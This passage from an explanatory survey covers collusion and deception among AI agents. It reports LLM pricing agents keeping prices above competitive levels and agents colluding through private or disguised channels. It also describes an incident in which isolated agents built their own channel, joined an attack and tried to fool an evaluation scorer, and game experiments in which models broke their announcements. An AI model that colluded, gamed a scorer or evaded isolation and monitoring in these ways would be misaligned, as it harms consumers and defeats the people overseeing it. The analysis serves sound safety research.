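The Q-learning agents had trained only against each other, and their prices fluctuated in ways the language model couldn't steer. This supports the idea that collusion between different algorithms is difficult, but a Q-learning agent trained against a language model might collude more successfully.

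A smaller test using GPT-5-mini, with five runs per condition, casts doubt on how much protection such differences offer. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, a patient and a myopic agent charged 2.00, and two agents with unequal data charged 2.09. Differences between agents again lowered prices, but all three averages were above the monopoly price of 1.92.

They are also signs of bad pricing. At 2.31 each seller earns about 23.9 per round, compared with 22.3 under competition, so shoppers pay far more and the sellers gain little. Two myopic GPT-5-mini agents made the opposite mistake and charged 1.05, which earns each about 2.3. The model seems to have treated a discount factor as a cue to price high or low rather than working out what it implied.

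### Instructions tuned for profit

People wrote the prompts in these experiments, but firms increasingly let software improve their prompts. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents compete in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another model then read the records and rewrote the strategic advice given to the agents, and the process repeated three times.

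The revised advice was for agents to think about their price relative to their competitor's, avoid exact ties and stop testing higher prices after a couple of poor results. It also included following a competitor's price upwards while keeping a steady discount. The prompt contained no mention of collusion, but sellers who followed this advice would tend to raise prices together.

Total profit didn't change significantly, because the agents already charged prices above the competitive level before any rewriting. But prices became steadier, and the two agents' profits became more equal. Each agent's profit also moved closer to its share of monopoly profit (p = 0.03, comparing the last round of rewriting with the start). The pattern carried over to four new markets. The evidence is only suggestive, because there were so few markets and several comparisons.

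Tian calls the result tacit collusion, since the sellers exchanged no messages and the rewriting model was told not to pass secrets through the prompt. But both sellers received the same advice, and the rewriting model's goal was to raise their combined profit. This arrangement is closer to two shops hiring one consultant to increase their joint earnings. The experiment is still realistic, because a software company might tune one pricing agent for all its customers. It doesn't show that two firms would reach the same result if each optimised its own prompt for its own profit. Either firm might instead find a prompt that exploits the other.

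### Human sellers in the market

*Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) mathematically analyses markets where AI systems set prices for some sellers and others continue to set prices themselves, as some will. In the model, N sellers repeatedly choose prices between 0 and 1, costs are zero, and the seller with the lowest price makes the whole sale. Competition would bring the price close to 0, but the AI sellers play an equilibrium of the repeated game, which can keep the price at 1.

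A human seller instead uses a no-regret strategy, which over a long period does nearly as well as always charging the single price that would have been best in hindsight.

Suppose ten AI sellers all charge 1 and share the sale, so each earns 0.1 per round. They threaten to charge 0.1 forever if anyone undercuts them. A human who replaces one of them tries undercutting and triggers the threat. The human then learns to charge just under 0.1 and makes every sale. The market price has fallen by 90%, but the human earns about as much as each seller did before.

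The AI sellers can choose threats that leave prices higher than this, but there is a limit to how much higher. A no-regret seller always captures a reasonable share of the money in the market. If prices stayed high after a seller switched to a no-regret strategy, that seller would earn more than before, so the original strategies could not have been an equilibrium.

Collina and colleagues construct an equilibrium in which the price after one such switch is about (1 + ln N)/N, which is 0.33 with 10 sellers and 0.06 with 100. They also prove that no equilibrium can keep prices above a fixed multiple of this amount. The proof requires that the seller who switches was earning no more than the median. If the most profitable seller switches, prices can stay close to 1.

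Several human sellers have a stronger effect. With M of them, the price can't exceed about M/e^(M−1), whatever the AI sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two human sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

All the results for a single human assume that the AI sellers don't change their strategies when the human arrives. If they can instead find a new equilibrium that takes the human into account, prices can stay close to 1 however many sellers there are. Language-model agents rewrite their plans every round, so this second assumption may describe them better. People may also not behave as the model assumes, since a shopkeeper may try to avoid a price war just as GPT-4 does.

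Laboratory experiments have had mixed results. Collina and colleagues cite two, by Normann and Sternberg (2022) and Werner (2024), in which prices rose as more sellers used algorithms. In a third, by Schauer and Schnurr (2023), markets that mixed people and algorithms could have lower prices than markets with only people, because the people and algorithms had trouble coordinating.

### Evidence from petrol stations

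The best-known field evidence comes from German petrol stations. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad and colleagues (2024) studied how profit margins changed when stations adopted pricing software. According to Keppo and colleagues, margins rose only where all the local competitors had adopted the software.

This pattern fits tacit collusion, which fails if one seller keeps undercutting. Better forecasting alone doesn't easily explain it, because a station that predicts demand more accurately should earn more whether or not the station across the road has the same software. The pattern also resembles the simulated markets where a language model could not keep prices high against a different kind of algorithm.

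But we can't tell from margins how the software kept prices up. It might have punished price cuts, or matched them so quickly that they no longer won customers. The study also didn't look at language models. Several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have recently adopted generative AI pricing tools, but Keppo and colleagues note that there is little public data on such uses because they are so new.

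Fish and colleagues cite broader evidence from a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. That could reflect collusion, but the software could equally have been good at finding what customers would pay. The petrol-station study is more informative because it compares places where some competitors adopted the software with places where all of them did. Repeating that comparison for language-model agents would require knowing which firms use them, and firms have little reason to disclose this.

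## Collusion through messages and shared aims

Sellers that see only each other's prices have to find a collusive arrangement by trial and error. If they can send messages, one of them can propose a plan. The two firms from the last section each earn 72 if both sell both products and 81 if they divide the products between them. But if both drop the same product, they compete in the other and earn only 36 each. Firms that chose which product to drop at random would choose the same one half the time and average 58.5, less than the 72 they earn by selling both. If one firm announces that it will take the first product, the other can avoid choosing the same one by taking the second.

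The announcement doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. A firm that adds the second product for one round, while its rival sells only that product, earns 101.25 instead of 81. If both firms then compete in both products forever, cheating is unprofitable only when the discount factor is at least (101.25 − 81)/(101.25 − 72) ≈ 0.69. Such messages are cheap talk, meaning that they don't directly affect payoffs and bind nobody. They let the firms immediately settle on one equilibrium and divide the roles in it, but each firm still needs a reason to keep to the plan.

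### Open, disguised and unspoken plans

When two agents agree on a price in plain words, an overseer who reads their messages can see what they are doing. The agents can avoid this by using a channel the overseer doesn't read, or by disguising the plan inside messages that look harmless, a practice called steganography. An overseer may read every disguised message and still miss the plan. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) drew attention to this risk.

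Copies of one model can sometimes cooperate without messages because they are alike, as an earlier section explained. But being alike is a disadvantage when a plan requires them to do different things. Two copies that reason identically about which product to keep will both keep the same one and earn 36 each. To choose differently, they need something that distinguishes them, such as a name or a message from one to the other. Messages are therefore useful to copies mainly for dividing up work.

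### Measuring collusion inside a team

Researchers who work on disguised messages study how agents could collude unnoticed. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study how often language models collude when they get the opportunity, using teams whose agents are supposed to cooperate. Each agent controls some of the team's choices, and the team's score is the sum of its members' rewards.

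By their definition, a coalition of two or more agents colludes if its choices reduce the team's score by at least some amount Δ compared with normal operation. This criterion alone would class two agents that are merely bad at the task as colluding, and it would miss a coalition that takes rewards from its teammates without changing the team's total.

The researchers therefore also measured who gains. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have earned by changing only its own choice. A coalition's advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the coalition's members. If two colluders have regrets of 0 and 1 and their other two teammates have regrets of 3 and 4, the advantage is 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. Separately, GPT-5.4 read the agents' messages and scored them from 0 to 5 for signs of collusion.

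The teams scheduled meetings, allocated software tasks or transferred patients between hospitals. In the main test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel and compared their team with teams that had only a public channel. They tested 19 models this way, first with ordinary cooperative prompts and then with prompts instructing the pair to maximise its own combined reward.

| Change after adding a private channel | Ordinary prompts | Prompts to favour the pair |
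|---|---|---|
| The pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |
| The score for suspicious messages rose by at least 1 | 2 of 19 models | 15 of 19 models |

Most models evidently will collude when told to, but the results for ordinary prompts are much weaker evidence. Nakamura and colleagues still conclude from this test that most models have a propensity to collude. If the channel had no effect and each model's advantage were equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more of the 19 would rise about a third of the time, and 15 or more would rise about 1% of the time.

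A private channel also gives two agents more opportunity to coordinate, which could improve their results without any disloyalty. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this effect from the effect of secrecy. In the example they print from an ordinary run, one agent tells the other which poster task it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work, which would be good teamwork on a public channel.

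### Plans that agents don't carry out

Agents that planned to collude in their messages often chose ordinary cooperative actions instead, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Across the 19 models, the correlation between suspicious messages and the pair's advantage was slightly negative, at −0.24 with ordinary prompts and −0.14 with prompts to favour the pair. Correlations this small could easily be chance with so few models. Still, there is no sign that the models with the most suspicious messages gained the most, so an overseer who read only the messages could worry about the wrong agents.

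One reason for the gap is that a coalition may lack the power to carry out its plan. In the hospital setting, one agent controlled the supply of shared resources. Coalitions that included it and tried to benefit themselves had regrets of 0.02 to 0.08, on a scale where 0 is best. Coalitions of ordinary departments that tried to benefit themselves without reducing the team's total had regrets of 0.2 to 0.32.

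The successful coalitions barely changed the team's overall regret, which stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as for honest teams. A manager who checked only the hospital's total performance would have found nothing wrong. Overall regret rose to between 0.16 and 0.3 only when the researchers told a coalition that included the resource agent to act against its own interests to harm the team.

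Poor coordination is another reason. In the software setting, colluders tried to influence their teammates by claiming authority or offering favours. In the worst cases, these tactics raised the coalition's own regret to more than two and a half times its usual level, because the colluders all went for the same attractive task. Subtler advice, which presented bad choices as helpful, worked more reliably.

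Most of these teams were copies of one model, and each team made its decisions once, so the experiments can't show whether different models would collude as readily or whether a coalition would last. The researchers also knew which agents might be colluding, whereas a real overseer would have to find them.

### About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone

Agents at OpenAI created their own communication channel in July 2026, during the cybersecurity evaluation that led to the attack on Hugging Face. The most detailed account of how they cooperated is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the report with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them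 joined the attack. About 95% of those involved were instances of one internal research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as required. They looked for a way to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway, and most joined the attack hoping to learn how the scorer worked. This is collusion in the sense used here, because the agents cooperated for their own benefit and defeated the purpose of the evaluation.

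The incident also shows how messages help near-copies coordinate. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board. Others passed parts of their work to other agents. In 9 of 30 randomly chosen runs, the agent had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents developed terms for owning, pausing and vetoing a task, and began signing messages cryptographically after one accidentally impersonated another. The system sometimes failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for vetoes, and others ignored requests to wait.

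METR noticed that agents often understood messages that seemed to contain too little context. It suggests that the agents could fill in the gaps because they were similar models working on similar tasks. If so, people may find messages between near-copies hard to follow even when nobody has tried to disguise them.

### A dilemma overcome or a shared aim?

The agents shared an aim to the extent that one agent's success did not prevent another's, and every agent with an impossible task would have benefited from a general way to fool the scorer. But finding one took effort, and whoever succeeded would probably post it for everyone. A selfish agent would have let the others do the work, so the agents still faced a social dilemma. METR did not notice any such free-riding and found few explicit trades.

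Some agents went further and risked their own tasks, or ended their own runs, to get information for the others. Suppose an agent has a chance p of passing its task if it carries on and no chance if it volunteers to run an experiment. The experiment would raise each of 300 other agents' chances of passing by 1 percentage point, for an expected gain of 3 passes. A selfish agent refuses whenever p is above zero. An agent that values each peer's success at a fraction w of its own volunteers if 3w is greater than p. If p is 60%, w must be above 0.2, but if p is 3%, w only needs to be above 0.01.

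Many of the real volunteers had little to lose. Recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their computing budgets, and some volunteers believed that the scorer would disqualify them whatever they did. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated until others urged it on, then reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The agent that first proposed one type of risky experiment cancelled its attempt because it risked failing its own task. It seems to have cared more about its own success than about its peers', so the agents did not act like parts of one mind with one goal.

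Yet pure self-interest can't explain the volunteers either. Repeated play gives selfish agents no reason to help near the end of their runs, but recruiters sought out agents whose runs were nearly over, and a number of them helped.

Hope of personal gain played a larger part in joining the attack than in volunteering. METR had AI agents classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period, allowing several motives for each. The classifiers found an interest in the scorer in 97 cases, an interest in task solutions or other agents' records in 89, an assignment from another agent in 25, and a wish to help peers or the group in 21.

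Those numbers are rough. METR's team had six days at OpenAI and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. The team did not check the motives in detail and warns that its AI analysts may have made the agents look better coordinated than they were.

Most plausibly, the agents largely wanted the same thing, and a modest concern for one another was enough to make them accept the sacrifice that remained. The source of that concern is unclear. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, but METR did not investigate whether this caused the behaviour. Some agents may have treated requests from the board as instructions, and one reasoned that it should obey the collective. They may also have cooperated because they were near-copies of one another, which would fit how Duclaux and colleagues describe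 the sacrifices, as apparently irrational for the individual agent.

Experiments could help separate these explanations. Researchers could give an agent a good chance of completing its task, then see whether it still sacrifices itself for agents from another developer. They could also compare agents that receive a direct request with agents that only learn that help would be useful.

### Drexler's case that designers can prevent collusion

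In 2022, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued against the view that advanced AI systems would always collude and so can't be trusted to check one another. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* restates his argument, which comes from an earlier report for the Future of Humanity Institute, and examines what would make collusion a losing strategy even for entirely selfish systems. It proposes having many systems answer questions and criticise one another's answers, so that people can rely on the group without trusting any single member.

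The argument assumes that collusion is fragile when it needs everyone to take part. Suppose 20 systems each decide whether to join a plot. If all join, each gains 10. Any system that refuses earns 0 and exposes the plot, so each system that joined loses 10. A selfish system should join only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that all 19 others will join. If the others decide independently, each must be at least 96% likely to join. This resembles the stag hunt with ten hunters, except that here people want the cooperation to fail.

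Designers must therefore make sure that one honest system is enough to stop a plot. If a small group can succeed alone, adding systems makes collusion more likely. Suppose a plot needs three members and each system independently has a 5% chance of being willing to join. The chance of finding at least three willing systems is about 8% among 20 systems and 88% among 100.

An honest system must also alert people when other systems do harm. In the July incident, one agent judged the attack malicious and stayed out of it, but that did not stop the others. METR searched the transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting people, but none of them did.

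Drexler's next premise is that designers can make the systems diverse, with different training histories, knowledge and roles, and can reward some of them for exposing others. But developers train their models on much of the same text with similar methods, and a company may well build its critics from the same model as the systems they check. If the other 19 systems always decide alike, joining is worthwhile for a system once there is a 50% chance that they will join, and that threshold doesn't rise with the number of systems. If the system expects the others to decide as it does, joining is clearly the better choice. Running a hundred copies of a model may therefore protect against collusion no better than running two.

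The evidence so far supports taking this objection seriously. Almost all the agents in the July incident were instances of one model, and the GPT-5.6 Sol agents that joined them came from the same company. METR had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse what the agents had done. METR found no case of the model lying to protect them, but couldn't rule this out. In the experiment by Keppo and colleagues, pricing agents of different sizes also colluded almost as well as identical ones.

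Drexler answers that designers can deliberately make systems different, and that a capable system would recognise that it was surrounded by systems unlike itself, including some assigned to catch it. This is reasonable, but it depends on how differently models from separate developers behave when they have an opportunity to collude. We can't learn this from the July incident, because one company trained all the agents.

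Giving the systems opposing goals is also harder than it looks, because their interests are completely opposed only if they want nothing beyond the contest between them. Suppose two critics compete for a reward worth 10, so each expects 5. Within that contest, one critic's gain is the other's loss. But if they could collude to seize something worth 100 and toss a coin for it, each would expect 50.

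The argument also assumes that designers can limit what the systems learn about one another and how often they interact. Each system would exchange information through a few controlled channels, know little about the wider situation and answer each question with no memory of earlier ones. These limits would remove the repeated interaction that tacit collusion depends on. But OpenAI also intended to isolate its agents, and several of them made sacrifices with no prospect of later reward. Critics add that very capable systems might infer one another's existence and cooperate without exchanging a message.

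Finally, Drexler argues that these precautions are practical because developers have other reasons to want them. Competing proposals and independent critics improve answers, and a model that doesn't change between questions gives more consistent results. This is convincing for the question-answering systems he has in mind, but less so for agents that work on long projects, which are more useful if they can remember earlier work and share tasks. Some of the agents in the July incident, for example, ran for days.

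Drexler claims only that some arrangements would prevent collusion, so examples of collusion under other arrangements don't refute him. The July agents, for example, were near-copies that could talk freely for days once they had found a channel, and their plan didn't need everyone to take part. To refute him, critics would have to show that no practical arrangement would work. But anyone who wants to rely on AI systems to check one another needs a particular arrangement that works, and has to test it with systems that would gain by colluding.

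## Deception between agents

AI systems can check one another's work only if they report their findings honestly. Agents that bargain or divide up tasks also depend on honesty, because each usually knows something the others don't. As an earlier section showed, private information can start a fight that both sides would rather avoid. Sharing that information could often prevent the fight, if the listener had a reason to believe the speaker.

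### What counts as deception

To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. Ward and colleagues formalized this definition for AI agents in 2023, and *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates it as three conditions. Agent A deceives agent B about a claim if A intentionally influences B's decision, B falsely believes the claim, and A does not believe it.

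Beliefs and intentions are hard to find inside a neural network, so the definition is based on behaviour. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. An agent intends a result if it would have been willing to act differently had the result been guaranteed whatever it did.

In their example, which we can apply to the two rival states, A is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only A knows which. A either defends a border post or retreats. B sees A's choice and decides whether to attack. B gets 1 for attacking a weak A or not attacking a strong one, and 0 otherwise. A gets 2 if B doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak.

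In equilibrium, A always defends and B attacks only if A retreats. A weak A gets 2 by defending and only 1 by retreating and being attacked. B learns nothing about A's strength from seeing it defend, but holding off is the right choice nine times out of ten.

When A is weak, all three conditions hold. B acts as though A were strong and would have attacked had it known A was weak. A knows that it is weak. A also intends to prevent the attack, because a weak A would retreat and get 3 if B were never going to attack. A still deceives B one time in ten, even though B understands A's strategy perfectly and has the odds right.

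The bluff works because weak types are rare. If A were strong only 20% of the time and every weak type defended, B would attack every defender. In equilibrium, a weak A would instead defend a quarter of the time, so that half of all defenders are strong, and B would attack half of all defenders.

Several kinds of behaviour resemble deception. Suppose one agent is selling a used van to another. Here, a lie is a statement the speaker believes is false.

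| What the seller's agent does | Lie? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|
| Says the engine is sound, because a faulty test gave a good result | No | No |
| Says nothing about the engine to a buyer that has no view of it | No | No |
| Answers a question about engine trouble with "a mechanic serviced it last month", which is true, to hide a fault | No | Yes, if the buyer concludes that the engine is sound |
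| Says a faulty engine is sound to a buyer that ignores all sales talk | Yes | No |
| Says it won't accept less than $9,000 when it would take $8,000 | Disputed | Yes, if the buyer believes it |
| Sincerely promises to hold the van until Friday, then sells it on Thursday | No | No |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) calls the third case a palter, and it isn't a lie under the most widely accepted definition of lying. Silence can also deceive. If the buyer already thinks the engine is sound, and the seller's agent keeps quiet to make the sale, its silence arguably meets the formal conditions for deception.

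The haggling case is a bluff under agreed rules. In *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, Carson describes a clear case of lying as one where, among other things, the speaker assures the listener that the statement is true. Experienced hagglers give no such assurance about their limits. A bluff can still be deception, because it can create a false belief, but the rules give the other side fair warning. The broken promise may be worse than the bluff, but when the agent made the promise, the buyer had an accurate view of its intentions.

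A precise definition also lets researchers screen for deception during training. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that tests an agent's strategy in every possible situation and rejects it if it ever deceives. They compared this method with training the agent as though its actions couldn't affect the other agent's decision. Both methods made A honest in the border game.

In the second game, the agent reported which of three numbers had come up, and in 10% of cases it would gain more if the listener guessed wrong. It could earn something only by influencing the listener, so an agent trained without being able to influence the listener learned nothing. The agent trained with the screening program learned to report honestly. But these games were tiny, and nobody can test an LLM agent in every possible situation.

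### When to believe a message that costs nothing

Cheap talk doesn't bind the speaker, so the listener has to consider what the speaker would gain by lying. Suppose a toy supplier's agent knows whether demand will be high or low, and a shop's agent must place a large or a small order. Demand is high with probability 0.4. The shop gets 10 if its order matches demand and 0 if it doesn't.

If the supplier has the same payoffs as the shop, its agent has no reason to lie, so the shop can follow its messages and each side gets 10.

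Now suppose the supplier also earns a commission c on every large order. When demand is high, it still wants a large order. When demand is low, a large order gives it c and a small one gives it 10, so it prefers to tell the truth as long as c is below 10. With a commission of 9, the two sides' interests differ, but the shop can still believe every message.

If c is above 10, the supplier always wants a large order and would say whatever produced one, so the shop learns nothing useful from its messages. The shop places a small order, which is right 60% of the time, and averages 6 instead of 10.

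The supplier loses as well. With a commission of 12, it would average 0.4 × 22 + 0.6 × 10 = 14.8 if it always told the truth and the shop believed it. The supplier instead averages 6 because the shop ignores it. It would therefore gain from rules that made its honesty credible, which the next section discusses.

Shared interests make communication possible but don't guarantee it. If the shop ignores all messages, the supplier may as well send them at random, and if the messages are random, the shop is right to ignore them. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one.

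Messages don't have to be true to be useful. Sobel (2019) points out in *Lying and Deception in Games* that players can swap the meanings of messages without changing the outcome. If the supplier always says "low" when demand is high and "high" when it is low, and the shop knows this, the shop still learns whether demand is high or low, even though every message is a lie.

In 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed the more realistic case of many possible states. They showed that if the sender always wants a somewhat higher action than the receiver does, no equilibrium reveals the exact state. At best, the sender can credibly say which of several ranges the state is in. The ranges can be finer when the two sides' interests are closer, and if those interests are too far apart, the messages carry no information.

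For example, suppose demand is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units. The shop wants to order exactly that amount, the supplier wants it to order 10 more, and each side's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred order. The shop can't trust exact figures, because the supplier would inflate them, but it can trust the supplier to say whether demand is below 30. The shop orders 15 if told that demand is below 30 and 65 otherwise, which is the average demand in each range. If demand is exactly 30, the supplier would like an order of 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so it doesn't mind which message it sends. At any lower demand it prefers an order of 15, and at any higher demand it prefers 65, so it reports the range truthfully. If the supplier wanted 25 or more extra units, the shop couldn't trust even a rough message like this.

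### A private plan, an announcement and an action

Shi and colleagues studied how language models use cheap talk in games with five agents and ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan for what it would do and what it would announce. The agents then announced their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements, before choosing what to do. Afterwards they saw everyone's actions and payoffs and rated one another's trustworthiness from 1 to 5. Those ratings became part of their instructions for the next round.

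The researchers used GPT-5.2, Llama-4-Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, and prompted each agent to maximise its own outcome. They tested 126 conditions, 18 with copies of one model and 108 with a mix of two models. They ran each condition 20 times, which produced about 126,000 choices.

For the groups of copies, the table shows the share of announcements that agents broke and, in brackets, the share of those breaks that the agent had already stated in its plan.

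| Game | Rules | GPT-5.2 | Llama-4-Maverick | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Order a cheap or expensive meal and split the bill equally | 96.7% (100%) | 98.4% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) |
| El Farol Bar | Stay home for 0, or go out for 10 if at most two go and −5 if more do | 49.3% (32%) | 98.6% (100%) | 36.6% (74%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Catch up to 5 fish each; nobody gets any if the total exceeds 15 | 74.2% (54%) | 10.1% (28%) | 53.8% (89%) |
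| Volunteer's Dilemma | Volunteers get 0 and the rest get 1; all get −5 if nobody volunteers | 29.2% (4%) | 65.7% (87%) | 61.9% (44%) |
| Public Goods | Give up to 5 tokens to a pool, which grows by half and is shared equally | 25.5% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) | 19.8% (92%) |
| Weakest Link | Choose an effort from 0 to 5; earn 3 × the lowest effort − 2 × your own | 15.3% (76%) | 25.0% (75%) | 0% (–) |

Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 ranged from 15.3% to 96.7%, Llama from 10.1% to 98.6%, and Claude from 0% to 61.9%. Of the three models, Llama broke its word most often in five of the games but least often in the fishing game, so a single honesty score for each model would be misleading.

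The differences between games partly fit the theory. Averaged over the three models, agents broke 13% of their announcements in Weakest Link and 74% in the Diner's Dilemma. In Weakest Link, an agent that plans to make little effort gains nothing by persuading the others to work hard. In the Diner's Dilemma, every agent gains if the others order cheap meals, whatever it orders itself.

Across all the single-model groups, agents had already stated about 79% of the breaks in their plans. In the other cases, agents changed their minds after the announcements, and some of these changes may have been reasonable. For example, an agent that offers to volunteer and then hears two others offer can stand down without harming anyone. The measure is also strict in the games with numbers, where an agent that announces a gift of 5 tokens and gives 4 counts as having broken its announcement.

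### More honest, but not always more cooperative

Repetition often made agents more honest. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, but only 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% in later rounds. The agents kept ordering the expensive meal but mostly stopped claiming that they wouldn't, so Claude's average payoff stayed at about 2.00, which is what everyone gets if all five order it.

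In the Public Goods game, GPT-5.2's rate of broken announcements fell from 97% in the first round to 5% in the last, and Claude's fell from 100% to 8%. Claude's average payoff rose from 5.00 to 6.07, while GPT-5.2's fell from 5.12 to 5.03, close to the 5.00 that agents get if nobody contributes. Claude's agents seem to have used their more honest announcements to cooperate, while GPT-5.2's agents truthfully announced that they would contribute almost nothing.

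Claude also became more honest in the fishing game, where the rate at which it broke its announcements fell from 95% to 41%. In Weakest Link, the only two models that had broken any announcements became more honest too. Llama barely changed in the Diner's Dilemma, El Farol or Public Goods.

GPT-5.2 became less honest in the Volunteer's Dilemma, where the rate at which it broke its word rose from 10% to a peak of 38% and ended at 33%. Shi and colleagues suggest that it learned to let others volunteer. But it stated only 4% of these breaks in its plans. If it was free-riding, it was not very successful, since its average payoff fell from −0.12 in the first round to −1.53 in the last.

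### Who loses when agents break their word

In the Diner's Dilemma, five agents split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap meal gives an agent 5 worth of enjoyment and costs 2, while an expensive one gives 10 and costs 8. If everyone orders the cheap meal, each gets 5 − 2 = 3. If everyone orders the expensive meal, each gets 10 − 8 = 2. An agent that switches to the expensive meal gains 5 in enjoyment and pays a fifth of the 6 it adds to the bill, so it gains 3.8 whatever the others order. Each of the other four loses 1.2.

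Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements in this game by saying they would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. They still earned 2.99 each, close to the highest payoff that all five agents can get at once. GPT-5.2 agents broke 96.7% of their announcements by promising to order the cheap meal and then ordering the expensive one, and they earned exactly 2.00 each.

Probably little deception took place, so these results don't show that deception can be harmless. GPT-5.2 agents ordered the expensive meal in all 1,000 of their choices, so no announcement changed what they did. By the behavioural definition, an agent has a belief about the others' orders only if it would act on it, and these agents apparently wouldn't have. The Llama agents ordered cheaply almost every time, although they kept hearing that the others would not. The two groups' payoffs differed because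 they ordered different meals. The average trust rating was below 1.2 out of 5 in both groups. Sobel observes that nobody can deceive a listener who ignores the message, which seems to apply to both groups.

Broken announcements lowered payoffs much more in the first round of the Volunteer's Dilemma. Llama agents announced 98% of the time that they would volunteer, but none of them did in any of the 20 runs, so every agent got −5. A single volunteer would have raised the group's total from −25 to 4. Presumably many agents did not volunteer because so many others had offered to, in which case they were misled by the same kind of false announcement they had made themselves. In the second round, Llama broke only 41% of its announcements and its average payoff rose to 0.07.

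In El Farol, almost every Llama agent announced it would go to the bar and then stayed home. They averaged 0.01 each, though two of them could have gone and earned 10 apiece. When Shi and colleagues put one Claude agent among four Llama agents, Claude averaged 7.40 if it announced first and 8.55 if it announced last, because it often went to the empty bar. The Llama agents still got about 0.04, so Claude's gain took almost nothing from them. The payoff gaps in this game are among the largest in the study, although the researchers describe them as minimal.

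### Why Llama lost in mixed company

The Diner's Dilemma also produced large gaps in mixed groups. The table gives average payoffs when one agent from a different model announced first.

| Lone agent | Other four | Lone agent's payoff | Payoff of each of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| Llama | Claude | 0.02 | 2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Llama | 4.15 | 2.60 |
| Claude | Llama | 5.99 | 1.95 |
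| Claude | GPT-5.2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| GPT-5.2 | Claude | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Shi and colleagues argue that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other two models treated them as cheap talk. When the other agents promised to order cheap meals, Llama ordered one and then had to help pay for their expensive ones. When Llama announced last, after hearing everyone else, its payoff fell further, to 0.23 among GPT-5.2 agents and −0.10 among Claude agents. They take this as a sign that the extra information only misled Llama more.

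Misplaced trust fits these results only partly. If the other four all order the expensive meal, a lone agent gets 2.00 by doing the same and −1.80 by ordering the cheap one. Llama's average of 0.02 among Claude agents therefore means it ordered the cheap meal about 52% of the time. But the Claude agents were deceptive only 14% of the time in this condition, so they must have announced most of their expensive orders truthfully, and Llama often ordered the cheap meal anyway. The GPT-5.2 agents were deceptive 79% of the time, yet Llama ordered the cheap meal in only about 31% of rounds with them. If misplaced trust were the main cause, Llama should have lost more with the GPT-5.2 agents, which were less honest.

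Perhaps Llama is more willing to order cheaply, whatever its partners announce. It did so in groups of its own copies, where nearly every announcement was of an expensive order. Researchers could check by giving Llama scripted partners whose announcements vary while their actions stay the same. Under either explanation, a firm that tested Llama only with other copies of Llama would have expected a payoff of about 3 and been badly wrong about its payoff with other models.

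Claude and GPT-5.2 had no such gap. In the first round, both usually announced a cheap order and placed an expensive one. By the fourth, both truthfully announced the expensive order. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4.0 while their payoffs stayed at 2.00. A high trust rating meant that an agent was predictable, even if it was not cooperative.

### What a written plan can show

An agent's plan is text that the model generated, and it may not reflect the process that produced the action. The plans may therefore be weaker evidence of intent than they seem, even when an agent writes "announce cheap, order expensive" and then does exactly that. For this reason, Shi and colleagues describe their measure as self-reported premeditation and warn against using their rates as estimates for agents in real use.

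The design of the prompts adds to the doubt. The planning prompt asked the agent separately what it would do and what it would say, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The later prompts included the plan, so an agent might have deceived others partly because it had just read its own plan to do so.

Fish and colleagues' method of rewriting a pricing agent's notes could help test whether plans affect behaviour. Researchers could replace a deceptive plan with an honest one before the final choice and see whether the action changes. They could also remove the planning stage. If agents still broke as many announcements, the plans would matter less.

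The behavioural definition suggests a test that doesn't rely on plans. Researchers could tell an agent that the others will order cheaply whatever it says. The agent would then have no reason to lie to influence them, so if it kept making false announcements, it would be doing so for some other reason, or for none. This test would be especially interesting for Llama, which claimed that it would order the expensive meal although it was hard to see what it could gain by saying so.

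### Hidden roles and competing for an audience

Other researchers study deception that has to last for a whole conversation. They often use games such as Mafia, in which a few players secretly work against the rest, who try to identify them and vote them out. *Hidden in Plain Text* (2026) argues that deceiving people in a social setting takes more than one false statement, because the deceiver has to keep up a coherent front throughout. It also notes that many AI versions of these games make players speak in turn rather than debate freely, which makes their results hard to compare with human play.

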